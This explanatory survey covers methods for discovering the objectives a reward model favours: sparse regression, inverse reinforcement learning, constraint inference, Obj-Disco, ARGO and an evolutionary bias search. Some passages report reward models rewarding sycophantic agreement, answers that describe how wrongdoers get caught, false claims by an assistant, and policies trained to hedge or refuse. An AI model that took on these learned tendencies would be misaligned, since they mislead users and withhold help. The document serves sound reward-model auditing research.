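Greedy selection can still choose the right objectives even if the test is not met. Suppose the reward is detail plus w times fewer refusals, with w between 0 and 1. The blend's inner product with the reward is 0.6(1 + w), which exceeds detail's inner product of 1 only if w is more than two-thirds. With a smaller w, greedy selection picks "more detail" first and "fewer refusals" second, and never picks the blend. So the vague candidate causes mistakes mainly when the reward depends about equally on the objectives it mixes.

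An analyst can't check Tropp's condition directly without knowing the true objectives, but there is a cruder version that needs only the candidates. Let μ be the largest absolute correlation between any two of them. Recovery of m objectives is certain if

m < ½(1/μ + 1).

This requires every correlation to be below 1/3 for two objectives and below 1/9 for five. Signal engineers can design waveforms to have low correlations, but descriptions of good writing, such as detail, length, clarity and thoroughness, are probably too correlated to meet either limit.

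Real rewards are also not exact sums of a few objectives, and for such rewards Tropp proves a weaker result. If the absolute correlations of any candidate with any m others sum to at most 1/3, the error after m steps is at most √(1 + 6m) times the smallest error possible with m candidates. With m = 5, the bound is about 5.6 times that smallest error.

Das and Kempe wanted to know why greedy methods often do well even when candidates are highly correlated, which results of this kind can't explain. They looked at how the gains from different candidates combine. A measure of fit is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that a candidate never adds more to a longer list than it would have added to a shorter one. R² is not submodular in general, and their submodularity ratio γ measures how far it departs from this. For a list L and a further set S of at most k candidates, divide

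(sum of the gains from adding each member of S to L separately)

by

(gain from adding all of S to L together).

The ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over every L drawn from the candidates the procedure selected and every such S outside L. A low γ means that some candidates are worth much more together than they appear to be individually, so a greedy procedure will overlook them.

In the three-candidate example, the worst case occurs once the blend is on the list. Adding either "more detail" or "fewer refusals" would then raise R² by 6.125 percentage points, but adding both would raise it by 28 points, so γ = (6.125 + 6.125)/28 = 0.4375. Das and Kempe prove that forward regression achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R² possible with k candidates. This guarantee is 63% when γ is 1 and 35% in this example, where the procedure actually achieves 78% of the best possible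 R².

The guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit is weaker, because the exponent is multiplied by another number that approaches zero when one candidate is nearly a combination of others. In the example it guarantees only 6%, even though both procedures choose the same two objectives. In tests on two real datasets and a synthetic one, some candidates were close to redundant, but the submodularity ratio stayed well above the older measures used to predict how greedy methods perform. This helps explain why greedy methods had been working better than theory suggested.

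These results support using a greedy procedure to get a good fit more than they support treating the accepted objectives as the true ones. Das and Kempe's guarantee concerns only R², and the pair "more engaging" and "more conversational" would fully satisfy it. Only Tropp's recovery condition covers which objectives are selected, and it requires candidates that overlap very little.

### Inverse reinforcement learning: adding features to a reward

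Robotics researchers used the same idea on a related problem well before anyone applied it to language models. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst watches an expert, such as a human driver, and tries to infer a reward that would lead to the same behaviour. Because nobody supplies scores, the analyst has to explain the difference between what the expert does and what an agent following the reward inferred so far would do.

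Most early methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a person had chosen, so they had the same weakness as a fixed rubric. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) presented a way to add features automatically. Its method, MMPBoost, uses a map of costs, or negative rewards. In each round, it fits the weights of the current features, and a planner finds the route with the lowest total cost. MMPBoost lowers the costs off the expert's route during this search, so the expert's route has to have the lowest original cost by a clear margin.

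If the planned route still differs from the expert's, the method trains a classifier to distinguish places on the two routes. The classifier's output for every point on the map becomes a new feature. Giving this feature a positive cost raises the cost of the planner's mistake and lowers the cost of the expert's route. The procedure then repeats.

In one test, people drew routes on an aerial photograph, and the only starting features were the greyscale image, blurred copies of it and a constant. No weighted sum of these was very useful, and the original method, which could not add features, planned nearly straight lines. The first feature that MMPBoost added was largely a road detector, although nobody had specified one.

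In another test, Ratliff and colleagues used 301 examples from an experienced operator driving a robot over rough ground by remote control. They started from the features of the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. Within a few rounds, the learned costs matched the operator's routes better than the engineered ones did. In one case, the engineered system planned a route through dense woods, while the learned system stayed on the path as the operator had.

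MMPBoost has trouble when many of the available features are irrelevant. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) proposed FIRL, which builds reward features by joining simple ones with "and", using only those relevant to the expert's behaviour. One such feature might be "in the right lane and driving fast". They compared the methods on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert, a lawful driver and an outlaw who drives fast but slows down near police cars.

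For the lawful driver, FIRL predicted the wrong action 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.2% for MMPBoost, 27.0% for the version that can't add features, and 42.7% for random choice. MMPBoost's additional features made no real difference. Its car drove a short distance and then slowed, averaging a speed of 1.07 compared with the expert's 2.41.

To help MMPBoost, Levine and colleagues then started it with one feature they knew to be relevant, whether the car was driving at the lowest speed. The error rate dropped to 24.1% and the average speed matched the expert's at 2.41. But in the videos, the lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane, and the outlaw car frequently sped past police cars. The summary figures had improved even though the reward did not capture the rules that distinguished the two drivers. Levine and colleagues attribute this to MMPBoost training its classifiers only on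 the two routes it is comparing, while FIRL considers every possible situation when it fits the reward.

### Inferring constraints one at a time

Sometimes the analyst knows the reward but not the prohibitions. For example, a driver may want to arrive quickly but must not exceed the speed limit. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a greedy method for this case with a clear objective, a stopping rule and a guarantee.

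They start with a model of the environment and assume that the expert usually, but not always, takes high-reward paths. The probability of a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the paths allowed. Adding a constraint rules out some paths. This makes Z smaller, so each path that remains becomes more probable. The best constraints are the ones that make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Since the rewards of the demonstrated paths don't change, the task is to

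rule out as much probability as possible, without ruling out any demonstrated path.

For example, suppose the known reward predicts that 50% of walkers will use door A, 30% door B and 20% door C, but every recorded walker uses C. Closing A raises the predicted probability of C from 20% to 40%, and closing B as well raises it to 100%. The evidence for a constraint is that people don't do something the reward predicts they would do.

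The objective has a useless solution, which is to forbid everything the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints that each forbid a single location, action or feature. They add these one at a time, always choosing the constraint that rules out the most remaining probability.

The procedure measures the KL divergence between the distribution of demonstrated paths and the distribution that the model predicts. It stops when the best available constraint would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold. If the current model gives a total probability p to the paths that a constraint would forbid, adding the constraint reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). The paper's threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a p of about 9.5%, so the procedure accepts a constraint only if the expert never violates it and the current model gives the paths that violate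 it a total probability above about 9.5%.

This goes wrong less often with more demonstrations. If a legal location lies on 9.5% of the expert's paths, there is a 37% chance that none of 10 demonstrations passes through it, and almost no chance that none of 100 does. In simulations on a nine-by-nine grid, the procedure also added fewer false constraints as the number of demonstrations increased. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the procedure sometimes matched the recorded paths very closely by adding constraints that did not exist.

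The guarantee compares the greedy choice with the best possible one. After i steps, the constraints chosen rule out at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the probability that the best set of i constraints would have ruled out. This is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. Unlike the results for weighted sums, it needs no condition on how the constraints overlap. Two constraints may forbid some of the same paths, but a path can only be ruled out once, so returns always diminish.

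With 100 demonstrations on the grid, the procedure correctly identified constraints on locations, actions and features, but it missed others. One missed constraint forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the model gave that move a low probability even without the constraint, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a rule.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle, then ran the procedure on the walks with it. The procedure placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, which was enough to make routes through the rest of it unlikely, but it also forbade three squares of open floor. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle and probably added more false constraints.

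The method's probability formula is also exact only when actions have predictable results, and a single demonstration that breaks a rule prevents the procedure from finding that rule. Later researchers kept the objective but often dropped the step-by-step search. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how these later methods alternate between adjusting a function that rates how permissible each action is and training a policy that obeys it. Such a function can cover situations too numerous to list, but it does not provide a short list of named constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective with an explicit penalty on the number of constraints, which the greedy version limits with its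 stopping threshold.

An analyst who has a reward model is in a better position than any of these researchers, because the model can score any response, including one that no policy would write. The forbidden diagonal move went undetected because it made no difference to the paths people took. If a reward model penalised such a move, scoring one would reveal the penalty. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. Obj-Disco uses the behaviour of successive checkpoints to choose which responses to examine, but it calculates the residual from the reward model's scores. It can therefore miss an objective if the checkpoints' responses do not vary in that respect, even though scoring other responses would have revealed it.

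## How does Obj-Disco find objectives and put them into words?

Obj-Disco, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, finds objectives by greedy search, without a ready-made list of candidates. The user supplies the reward model, a set of prompts, several checkpoints of a policy trained on that reward, and k, the number of objectives wanted. In each round, a language model reads some of the policy's answers and suggests what changed during training, and the procedure selects the suggestion that best explains the reward. The output is a list of short phrases, each with a weight and a few response trajectories that illustrate it. The weighted phrases form the discovered reward, a readable substitute for the original.

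### The error that each round reduces

With T checkpoints, and π_t as the policy at checkpoint t, the full formula for Obj-Error is

Obj-Error = √[ (1/T) Σ_t average of (r(x, y) − C(r₁(x, y), …, r_i(x, y)))² ],

where the average runs over prompts x and the responses y that π_t writes to them. Every checkpoint counts equally, so the explanation has to fit the rewards of early answers as well as late ones. Each round adds the objective that lowers this error the most.

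C is a linear regression, and the procedure refits all its weights each time it tries a new objective. In practice, Chen and colleagues fit the weights on earlier checkpoints and measure the error on later ones. For example, if they saved the policy at steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500, they would fit the weights on the first four checkpoints and choose the candidate with the lowest error on the last. This makes them less likely to choose a candidate that fits the early answers by luck.

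The weights must also be zero or positive, because the method assumes that objectives increase during training. A quality that declines can be included as its opposite, such as "fewer refusals" instead of "more refusals". Requiring nonnegative weights rules out the misleading pair from the earlier example, "more engaging" at 3.4 and "more conversational" at −2.4, unless the proposer suggests "less conversational". An accepted objective can also get a weight of exactly zero if its best weight would otherwise be negative.

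### Which answers the proposer reads

A round begins with 100 randomly chosen prompts. Every checkpoint answers each prompt, the reward model scores the answers, and the procedure averages the squared residuals over the checkpoints. It keeps the 25 prompts with the largest averages.

The accepted objectives explain these 25 prompts worst, so the effects of a missing objective should be easiest to see there. Averaging over checkpoints also prevents one strange answer from determining whether a prompt is selected.

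However, a prompt can have a large residual that no description of how its answers changed will explain. The Bradley–Terry formula lets a reward model add a different constant to the scores for each prompt. If the model scores every answer to one prompt two points lower than usual, that prompt will have a large residual at every checkpoint. An analyst could avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the objective scores before fitting.

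### From trajectories to candidate objectives

The proposer reads whole response trajectories. In one of the paper's examples, the policy summarises a Reddit post by someone whose drunk neighbours made noise on the fire escape at night. The first checkpoint's summary mentions only that the writer wants an idea for a sign to put on the neighbours' door. The last checkpoint's summary includes the drinking, the fire escape and the request for a graphic to print. Obj-Disco used this trajectory to illustrate the objective "Enhance response completeness".

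The proposer receives three trajectories at a time and must suggest two candidate objectives for each batch. Twenty-five prompts make nine batches, the last with a single trajectory, so a round produces at most 18 candidates. The proposer must identify objectives that the model appears to be optimising for across all the trajectories in the batch. Each candidate should show a clear trend, "whether good or bad", and be specific, distinct from the others and understandable to a typical person. It must be a phrase of five to ten words with no explanation. The proposer also receives the list of objectives already accepted, which discourages repeats.

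A trajectory consists of a prompt and the responses to it, without the reward scores. The residual therefore affects which responses the proposer reads, but only the next step can filter out changes unrelated to the reward, because it compares each candidate objective with the actual scores.

The examples in the instructions may also influence the results by making the proposer more likely to suggest objectives about harm, detail or clarity. The sample objectives are "Minimize harmful content", "Increase specificity of details in response" and "Improve clarity and coherence", and a later line gives "Maximize harmful content" as an example of good phrasing.

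### Scoring the candidates and selecting one

A phrase such as "Increase specificity of qualifications and details" is too vague for a judge to apply consistently. So a language model writes three sample responses to a prompt from the dataset: a poor one worth 2 or 3 points out of 10, an average one worth 5 or 6, and an excellent one worth 8 or 9. It then uses them to write a scoring guide with criteria for five bands, from 1–2 to 9–10. The judge reads the phrase, the guide, the samples, the prompt and the response being scored, writes out its reasoning, and gives a whole number from 1 to 10. The procedure rescales this score to between 0 and 1.

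Since a model writes the guide and samples for each objective, the phrase does not fully define the objective. Two runs might both find "increase response detail" but reward different things under that name. Anyone who wants to reuse a discovered objective should save its guide and samples as well as its wording.

After every candidate has been scored, the procedure fits the regression once for each and selects the one with the lowest Obj-Error. The rule sets no minimum reduction in error, so even if all 18 candidates are poor, the best of them still moves on to the acceptance tests.

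Scoring is the most expensive step. Five checkpoints answering 100 prompts produce 500 responses, so scoring 18 candidate objectives on all of them would take 9,000 calls to the judge in one round. Chen and colleagues note that the method is feasible only when the proposer and judge are relatively cheap models, such as GPT-4o-mini.

### The two acceptance tests

The first test is meant to check that people can understand the objective. A panel of language models scores the same responses using the phrase, and the procedure compares the judge's scores with the panel's average. The objective passes if

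average of |judge's score − panel's average score| ≤ 0.15,

taken over the responses of all checkpoints. On the judge's ten-point scale, this allows a typical disagreement of about one and a half points.

That limit is reasonable when responses vary widely, but less so if nearly every response scores between 0.8 and 0.9 for politeness. Two judges could then disagree completely about which responses are more polite and still never differ by more than 0.1. A test based on the correlation between their scores would reveal this disagreement. In addition, the panel consists of models, not people, and in a small user study Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.50 between people's scores and the model's.

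The second test requires a predictable trend. Let V_t be the average score on the objective at checkpoint t. The procedure predicts each V_t from the averages before it, using a curve from one of four families:

| Family | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | at + b | Steady change |
| Logarithmic | a ln t + b | Fast at first, then slower, with no ceiling |
| Power law | c − at^(−b) | Slow approach to a ceiling |
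| Exponential | S + g(1 − e^(−h(t−1))) | Quick approach to a ceiling |

The objective passes if, for at least one family, the mean squared error of these predictions is no more than 0.12.

This threshold is very loose. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so the typical prediction can miss by more than a third of the scale. Suppose the averages at four checkpoints are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which few people would call a trend. With only one earlier value, the natural prediction for the second checkpoint is 0.5, which misses by 0.2. A straight line through the first two values predicts 0.9 for the third, which misses by 0.5. The best line through the first three predicts 0.43 for the fourth, which misses by 0.17. The mean of the squared misses is 0.106, so the objective passes.

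An objective that never changes passes the test with an error of zero. An objective that falls from 0.65 to 0.35 in equal steps also passes, even if the prediction is just the average of all earlier values, which gives an error of 0.024. Fitting one curve to all the checkpoints at once would make the test even weaker, because a flat line halfway between the highest and lowest averages would pass whenever those averages were less than 0.69 apart.

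A lower threshold would help only to a limited extent, because the runs have so few checkpoints. There are five in the runs that use public reward models and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Most of the other runs have four, at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300. The power law and exponential curves each have three adjustable parameters, so they can pass close to four points in many arrangements. Any preference for real trends therefore comes mostly from the proposer's instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds may need careful tuning.

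If the selected objective passes both tests, it joins the list. If it fails either one, the list stays as it was and a new round begins with a new random sample of prompts. The procedure does not go back to the runner-up, even if that candidate reduced the error almost as much. It stops when the list contains k objectives.

### Choosing trajectories to illustrate an objective

A phrase like "enhance response completeness" can mean many things, so Obj-Disco attaches up to about five trajectories to each objective. To choose them, it draws 100 prompts at random and searches for a small set of trajectories that follow the overall trend and cover different subjects.

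For the first requirement, it compares a trajectory's scores u₁, …, u_T with the fitted trend f(t):

fidelity = e^(−Σ_t (u_t − f(t))²).

A trajectory that matches the trend exactly gets 1, and larger departures bring the value closer to 0. For the second requirement, the procedure groups the prompts by topic and adds up the square roots of the number of trajectories chosen from each group. The first trajectory from a group adds 1 to this total, but the second adds only 0.41 and the third 0.32. The quantity to maximise is

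F = (1 − λ) × total fidelity + λ × diversity,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the set already has one trajectory about cooking. Another cooking trajectory with a fidelity of 0.95 would add 0.68 to F, while one about coding with a fidelity of 0.6 would add 0.80, so the procedure would choose the coding trajectory.

Obj-Disco builds the set greedily, adding whichever trajectory raises F the most. Because F always has diminishing returns, the resulting set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible F.

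However, a high F does not ensure that people will find the examples helpful, because fidelity measures closeness to the average trend, which may be slight. If the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.65 over five checkpoints, a trajectory that stays at 0.625 has a fidelity of 0.998, while one that climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 has a fidelity of 0.83, even though it would illustrate the objective far better.

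The paper's example trajectories vary in how clearly they show an objective. For the objective "Provide more concrete examples and details", the answers in one trajectory, about Swedish metal music, grow from two sentences to a numbered list of four points. In another, about microbes that make methane, the first answer names three species, the third names one and the last names two. Someone who saw only the second trajectory might conclude that the answers were becoming less concrete. In a user study, participants identified objectives more often from these selected trajectories than from random ones, but most of their answers were still wrong.

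### What the discovered lists look like

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three public reward models, using the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same HH-RLHF prompts. They ran it three times for each reward model and reported these objectives, among others (the table rewords some of them):

| Reward model | Discovered objective | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | Increase factual accuracy and correctness of information | 0.66 |
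| | Reduce explicit and inappropriate content generation | 0.48 |
| | Increase use of varied and domain-specific vocabulary | 0.34 |
| | Reduce repetitive and looping text generation | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | Enhance coherence and logical structure in explanations | 1.20 |
| | Incorporate empathetic validation and normalization of feelings | 0.44 |
| | Stay away from sensitive or harmful questions | 0.37 |
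| | Show more refusal and caution toward unethical requests | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-1B | Be more cautious and ambiguous about controversial subjects | 0.37 |
| | Include more disclaimers about safety and ethics | 0.29 |

Objective scores run from 0 to 1, so raising an answer's coherence score from the minimum to the maximum would add 1.20 to its reward from Skywork-Llama-3B if nothing else changed.

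Weights from different reward models are harder to compare because they are in units of the reward, and one model may spread its scores over a wider range than another. Unless an analyst has put the rewards on a common scale, the larger weights for Skywork-Llama-3B do not mean that coherence matters more in that model than accuracy does in DeBERTaV3.

From these lists, Chen and colleagues infer that the policy trained on the smaller Skywork model learned to hedge, while the one trained on the larger model learned to refuse. Knowing this would help a developer choose between them. But the proposer is random, and they acknowledge that repeated runs on the same reward may produce different lists. With three runs per model, some of the difference could be due to randomness in the search. Scoring both policies' answers for hedging and refusal would test the inference more directly.

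The lists also depend on the prompts. Chen and colleagues kept the DeBERTaV3 reward model and changed the dataset. HH-RLHF led to objectives about accuracy and avoiding speculation on sensitive topics. Reddit posts led to concise summaries and the inclusion of emotional context, and a set of mathematics and logic prompts led to step-by-step reasoning. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which covers many subjects, led to recommendations about flavours and ingredients. Chen and colleagues propose using such comparisons to choose training data. A discovered list therefore describes how the reward model behaves on one set of prompts and may omit objectives that matter on other prompts.

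### How many objectives to ask for

Users rarely know the right number of objectives, k, in advance. Chen and colleagues recommend adding objectives and measuring how much each lowers Obj-Error on held-out data. The user stops when the improvement falls below a chosen threshold, or when a new objective has nearly the same meaning as an earlier one.

This can end the search too early. In the earlier example with the vague "more engaging" candidate, the second objective explained only another 6% of the reward's variance, but the third explained the remaining 22%. A user who required an improvement of at least ten percentage points would have stopped before finding "fewer refusals".

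Asking for too many objectives has its own cost. In one test, Chen and colleagues built a reward from three objectives with equal weights: thoroughness, ethical behaviour and clarity. They then had Obj-Disco find five. In order, it returned

1. Enhance response completeness and detail
2. Minimize inappropriate or harmful suggestions
3. Improve clarity and precision in explanations
4. Strengthen empathetic engagement with users
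5. Enhance engagement through personalized follow-up questions

The first three correspond closely to the true objectives. The last two are not in the reward, yet both passed the acceptance tests. Chen and colleagues describe them as related or narrower objectives that the procedure adds late in the search to reduce the remaining residual. Some residual is bound to remain, because "completeness and detail" is not quite the same as "thoroughness" and the judge makes errors. Empathy may happen to correlate with that residual. A user who did not know the true reward would have no obvious reason to distrust the last two.

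The match on the first three is also less impressive than it looks, because the proposer's instructions include sample objectives about nearly the same three qualities (harmful content, specific details and clarity). A reward built from less predictable objectives would be a harder test.

### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues tested several design choices on the same artificial reward, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and running six trials of each version. They measured the results with Model-Fit, which is the average original reward earned by a policy trained on the discovered reward, divided by the average earned by a policy trained on the original reward.

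Replacing the linear regression with gradient boosting or a small neural network, both of which can capture interactions between objectives, made little difference. This supports using linear regression, the simplest option, but only for this reward, which is itself a weighted sum. A real reward model might, for example, give higher scores for detail only when the answer is accurate, and a linear formula would miss that interaction, while the other two methods could represent it.

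Batches of 3, 10 and 25 trajectories also gave similar results. Asking for two candidates per batch worked better than asking for one, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the wider choice. These two findings are hard to reconcile. With two candidates per batch, increasing the batch size from 3 to 25 cuts the number of candidates in a round from 18 to 2, a much larger cut than going from two per batch to one. Perhaps the proposer makes better suggestions when given more trajectories at once, which would offset the loss. The differences could also be noise, or the three objectives may be so easy to guess that a couple of suggestions are often enough.

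The remaining comparison on this reward was with Obj-Disco-Static, which used only the starting model and the final policy and often had a lower Model-Fit than the full method. Answers from the intermediate checkpoints may help the proposer distinguish a steady change from an accidental difference between two texts. They also give the regression more responses to fit, which could also explain the higher Model-Fit. Giving the proposer two checkpoints but the regression all of them could separate these explanations.

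The answer matters in practice because many analysts cannot get intermediate checkpoints. Companies with closed models do not release these checkpoints, and storing many copies of a very large model is expensive. Chen and colleagues tested the selection of high-residual prompts separately in their study of harmful objectives.

### Using the method on supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning, trains a model to reproduce example answers and has no reward model. Chen and colleagues instead use the negative of its training loss as the reward. The loss is high when the model assigns the example answers a low probability.

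Chen and colleagues tried Obj-Disco with Llama-3.1-8B on the Skywork dataset, which contains mathematics, coding and safety prompts. It found "Suppress generation of harmful or discriminatory content" with a weight of 0.048, "Increase mathematical problem-solving accuracy and correctness" with 0.025, and "Enhance step-by-step logical reasoning structure" with a weight that rounds to zero. They argue that the weights' small size does not matter, because only their relative size shows which objectives are more important. They also point out that the objectives match the dataset's contents.

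The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because a language model that read a few of the prompts could guess as much. Also, unlike a reward model, which applies the same standard to every checkpoint, the loss depends on the checkpoint and normally falls during training. Any quality that increases over the same period will therefore correlate with the negative loss, whether or not learning it helped to reduce the loss. An analyst could check for this by comparing responses within a single checkpoint, where training progress cannot produce the correlation.

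## What other methods find objectives without a fixed list?

Four other discovery methods don't need the checkpoints that Obj-Disco requires. ARGO searches for a whole rubric at once. An evolutionary search looks only for faults in the reward model. RewardExplainer trains a model to explain individual comparisons. WIMHF extracts numerical features from preference data, then describes them in words.

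Two earlier methods appeared in 2024. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier et al., 2024) has a language model propose principles that might explain each human choice, such as "select the more polite output", and keeps a short list of those that best reproduce the choices. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) has a language model list the ways two chatbots' answers differ, then look for further differences in the answers that the list matched to the wrong chatbot. Obj-Disco similarly searches where its residual is large.

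### Searching for a whole rubric

Sodhi and colleagues call their method of training a rubric writer Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). The judge that applies the rubrics is a reasoning model, which stays fixed during training.

For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, the reward model gives a probability that y₁ beats y₂, and so does the judge when it uses the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

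average of KL(reward model's probabilities ‖ judge's probabilities, given the rubric).

Suppose the reward model gives y₁ an 80% chance of winning. If the judge also gives 80%, the pair adds nothing to the average. A judgement of 50% adds 0.19, and one of 20% adds 0.83. If the reward model instead gives 52%, a judgement of 48% adds only 0.003, although a simple count of agreements would record it as an error. The objective therefore depends mostly on pairs where the reward model's probability is far from 50%.

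Each iteration has four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces several rubrics, each with its own criteria, descriptions and scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a training set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is the judge's agreement with the reward model.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes high-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's prompt to include feedback on what worked.

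Scoring whole rubrics avoids one weakness of greedy selection, which is that a vague objective such as "more engaging" can be chosen first and distort the later choices. Each new rubric can instead start from scratch. But a rubric with eight criteria gets only one score. If the judge relies on five of them, the other three do no harm and may stay in. To find out which criteria matter, an analyst would have to delete them one at a time and rerun the judge.

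Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models, one trained on the preferences of Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other on those of Population B, experts who know more about OpenAI's policies. One of the best rubrics for Population A puts relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"), and accuracy fourth out of eight categories. A top rubric for Population B starts with giving exactly what the user asked for, with few extras, and puts factual integrity second.

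The rubrics also describe narrower tendencies. For Population A, the reward model appears to favour responses that confirm the user's premise in a confident tone, and to penalise a refusal to guess. For Population B, it appears to penalise lists of options, invented details and claims to have done something impossible, such as sending an email. It also favours refusals under 60 words.

Sodhi and colleagues describe the pattern in Population A as mild sycophancy and warn that training on it could repeat the problem with GPT-4o. The concern is reasonable, but the rubrics are weaker evidence about the people themselves. They note that the two populations saw different prompts and responses, which also affects the rubrics. The language model that writes the rubrics has also probably learned in training that chatbot users tend to like confident agreement. It could add a line about this from general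 knowledge, and a high score for the whole rubric would not confirm that line.

The rubrics for Population B changed form during training. Many rubrics from the first 200 steps had strict rules, such as a cap on the overall score for any response that falsely claimed to have just checked the latest data. Between steps 200 and 599, rubrics used percentage weights instead, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. Later rubrics dropped most of the rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Accuracy rose sharply around the time of each change.

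The most accurate rubrics only partly explain a reward. In the formula r ≈ C(r₁, …, r_k), they list the objectives but leave the judge to decide how to combine them, which is C. For example, a developer can read in the rubric that accuracy and directness both count, but not how much directness makes up for an error.

On Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which makes the pattern easier to learn. The gap doesn't show that the first set of rubrics describes the users better, because accuracy here may mean agreement with the reward model, as it does in the main experiments. If so, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels have an advantage, and the judge still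 disagrees with the reward model on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

ARGO also worked outside chat, when Sodhi and colleagues applied it to a reward model trained on people's comparisons of web pages with the same content but different designs. The resulting rubric put the most weight on content quality, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to the better-looking of two pages even though its buttons were broken.

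ARGO requires only the reward model's scores on a set of response pairs and enough computing power to train the rubric writer and run the judge many times. It learns one rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge may be too coarse for a domain that includes both sales reports and legal documents, because people want different things from each.

### Evolving candidate biases

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for qualities that raise the reward but make a response worse, rather than trying to explain the whole reward. It calls each quality an attribute, which a response either has or lacks.

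The method relies on counterfactual pairs. For an attribute A, they define the reward model's bias as

R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)],

where the average runs over prompts and over the pairs for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the judge and compares the two versions in each pair. The judge's measure is

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A,

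with a tie counting as half. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. This definition cannot detect a fault that the judge shares. If both the reward model and the judge favour long-winded answers, long-windedness does not count as a bias.

To make the pairs, a language model adds the attribute to a response while changing as little else as possible. It is instructed to leave existing mistakes alone and to keep the length, style and tone about the same. The version "without A" is usually the original response, because most responses lack the attribute. This saves money, but only one version has been through the rewriter. Any other change the rewriter tends to make, such as correcting typos, is therefore counted as part of the attribute's effect. Reber and colleagues addressed this problem by rewriting twice.

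Wang and colleagues instead use three rewriters from different companies for the final tests, assuming that the rewriters will have different tendencies. The reward changes from any two rewriters correlated at about 0.5, so the choice of rewriter still considerably affects the result for an individual pair.

The search covers one topic at a time because a reward model's preferences can depend on the request. Adding a list to a response changed the reward by an average of only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 20 topics, such as common Python errors and the interpretation of dreams, and had language models generate prompts for each.

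The procedure for each topic has five stages:

1. **Propose.** Six open models, with about 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The procedure reverses the scores it shows to this proposer, so the proposer believes that it is looking for features of bad answers. Similar suggestions are merged, leaving about 64.
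2. **Measure.** A rewriter makes counterfactual pairs for each attribute, and the procedure calculates R(A) and then J(A).
3. **Select.** The procedure removes up to 40% of the attributes for low values of R(A) and up to 30% for high values of J(A). From the rest, it keeps the 16 that offer the best combinations of the two.
4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute. These compete with their parents in the next round.
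5. **Validate.** After five rounds, the last ten candidates go through stricter tests on new prompts with all three rewriters. The researchers then remove duplicates and any attributes that people would not consider undesirable.

The selection stage uses the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Suppose one attribute has an R of 2.0 and a J of 0.4, a second has 1.0 and 0.1, and a third has 0.8 and 0.3. The second beats the third on both measures because its R is higher and its J is lower. No attribute beats the first or second on both, so those two are on the frontier, and the third is kept only if there is room.

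Wang and colleagues applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

Some of the ten are clear faults. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught. It also favoured answers in which the assistant, asked about its experience, claimed to learn continuously from interactions. Others are harder to call faults, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, or briefly explaining technical terms. In these cases, the reward model and Claude disagree, and a reader could side with either.

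The most surprising bias was a preference for three spaces between words, which appeared on questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search reached it through several mutations:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
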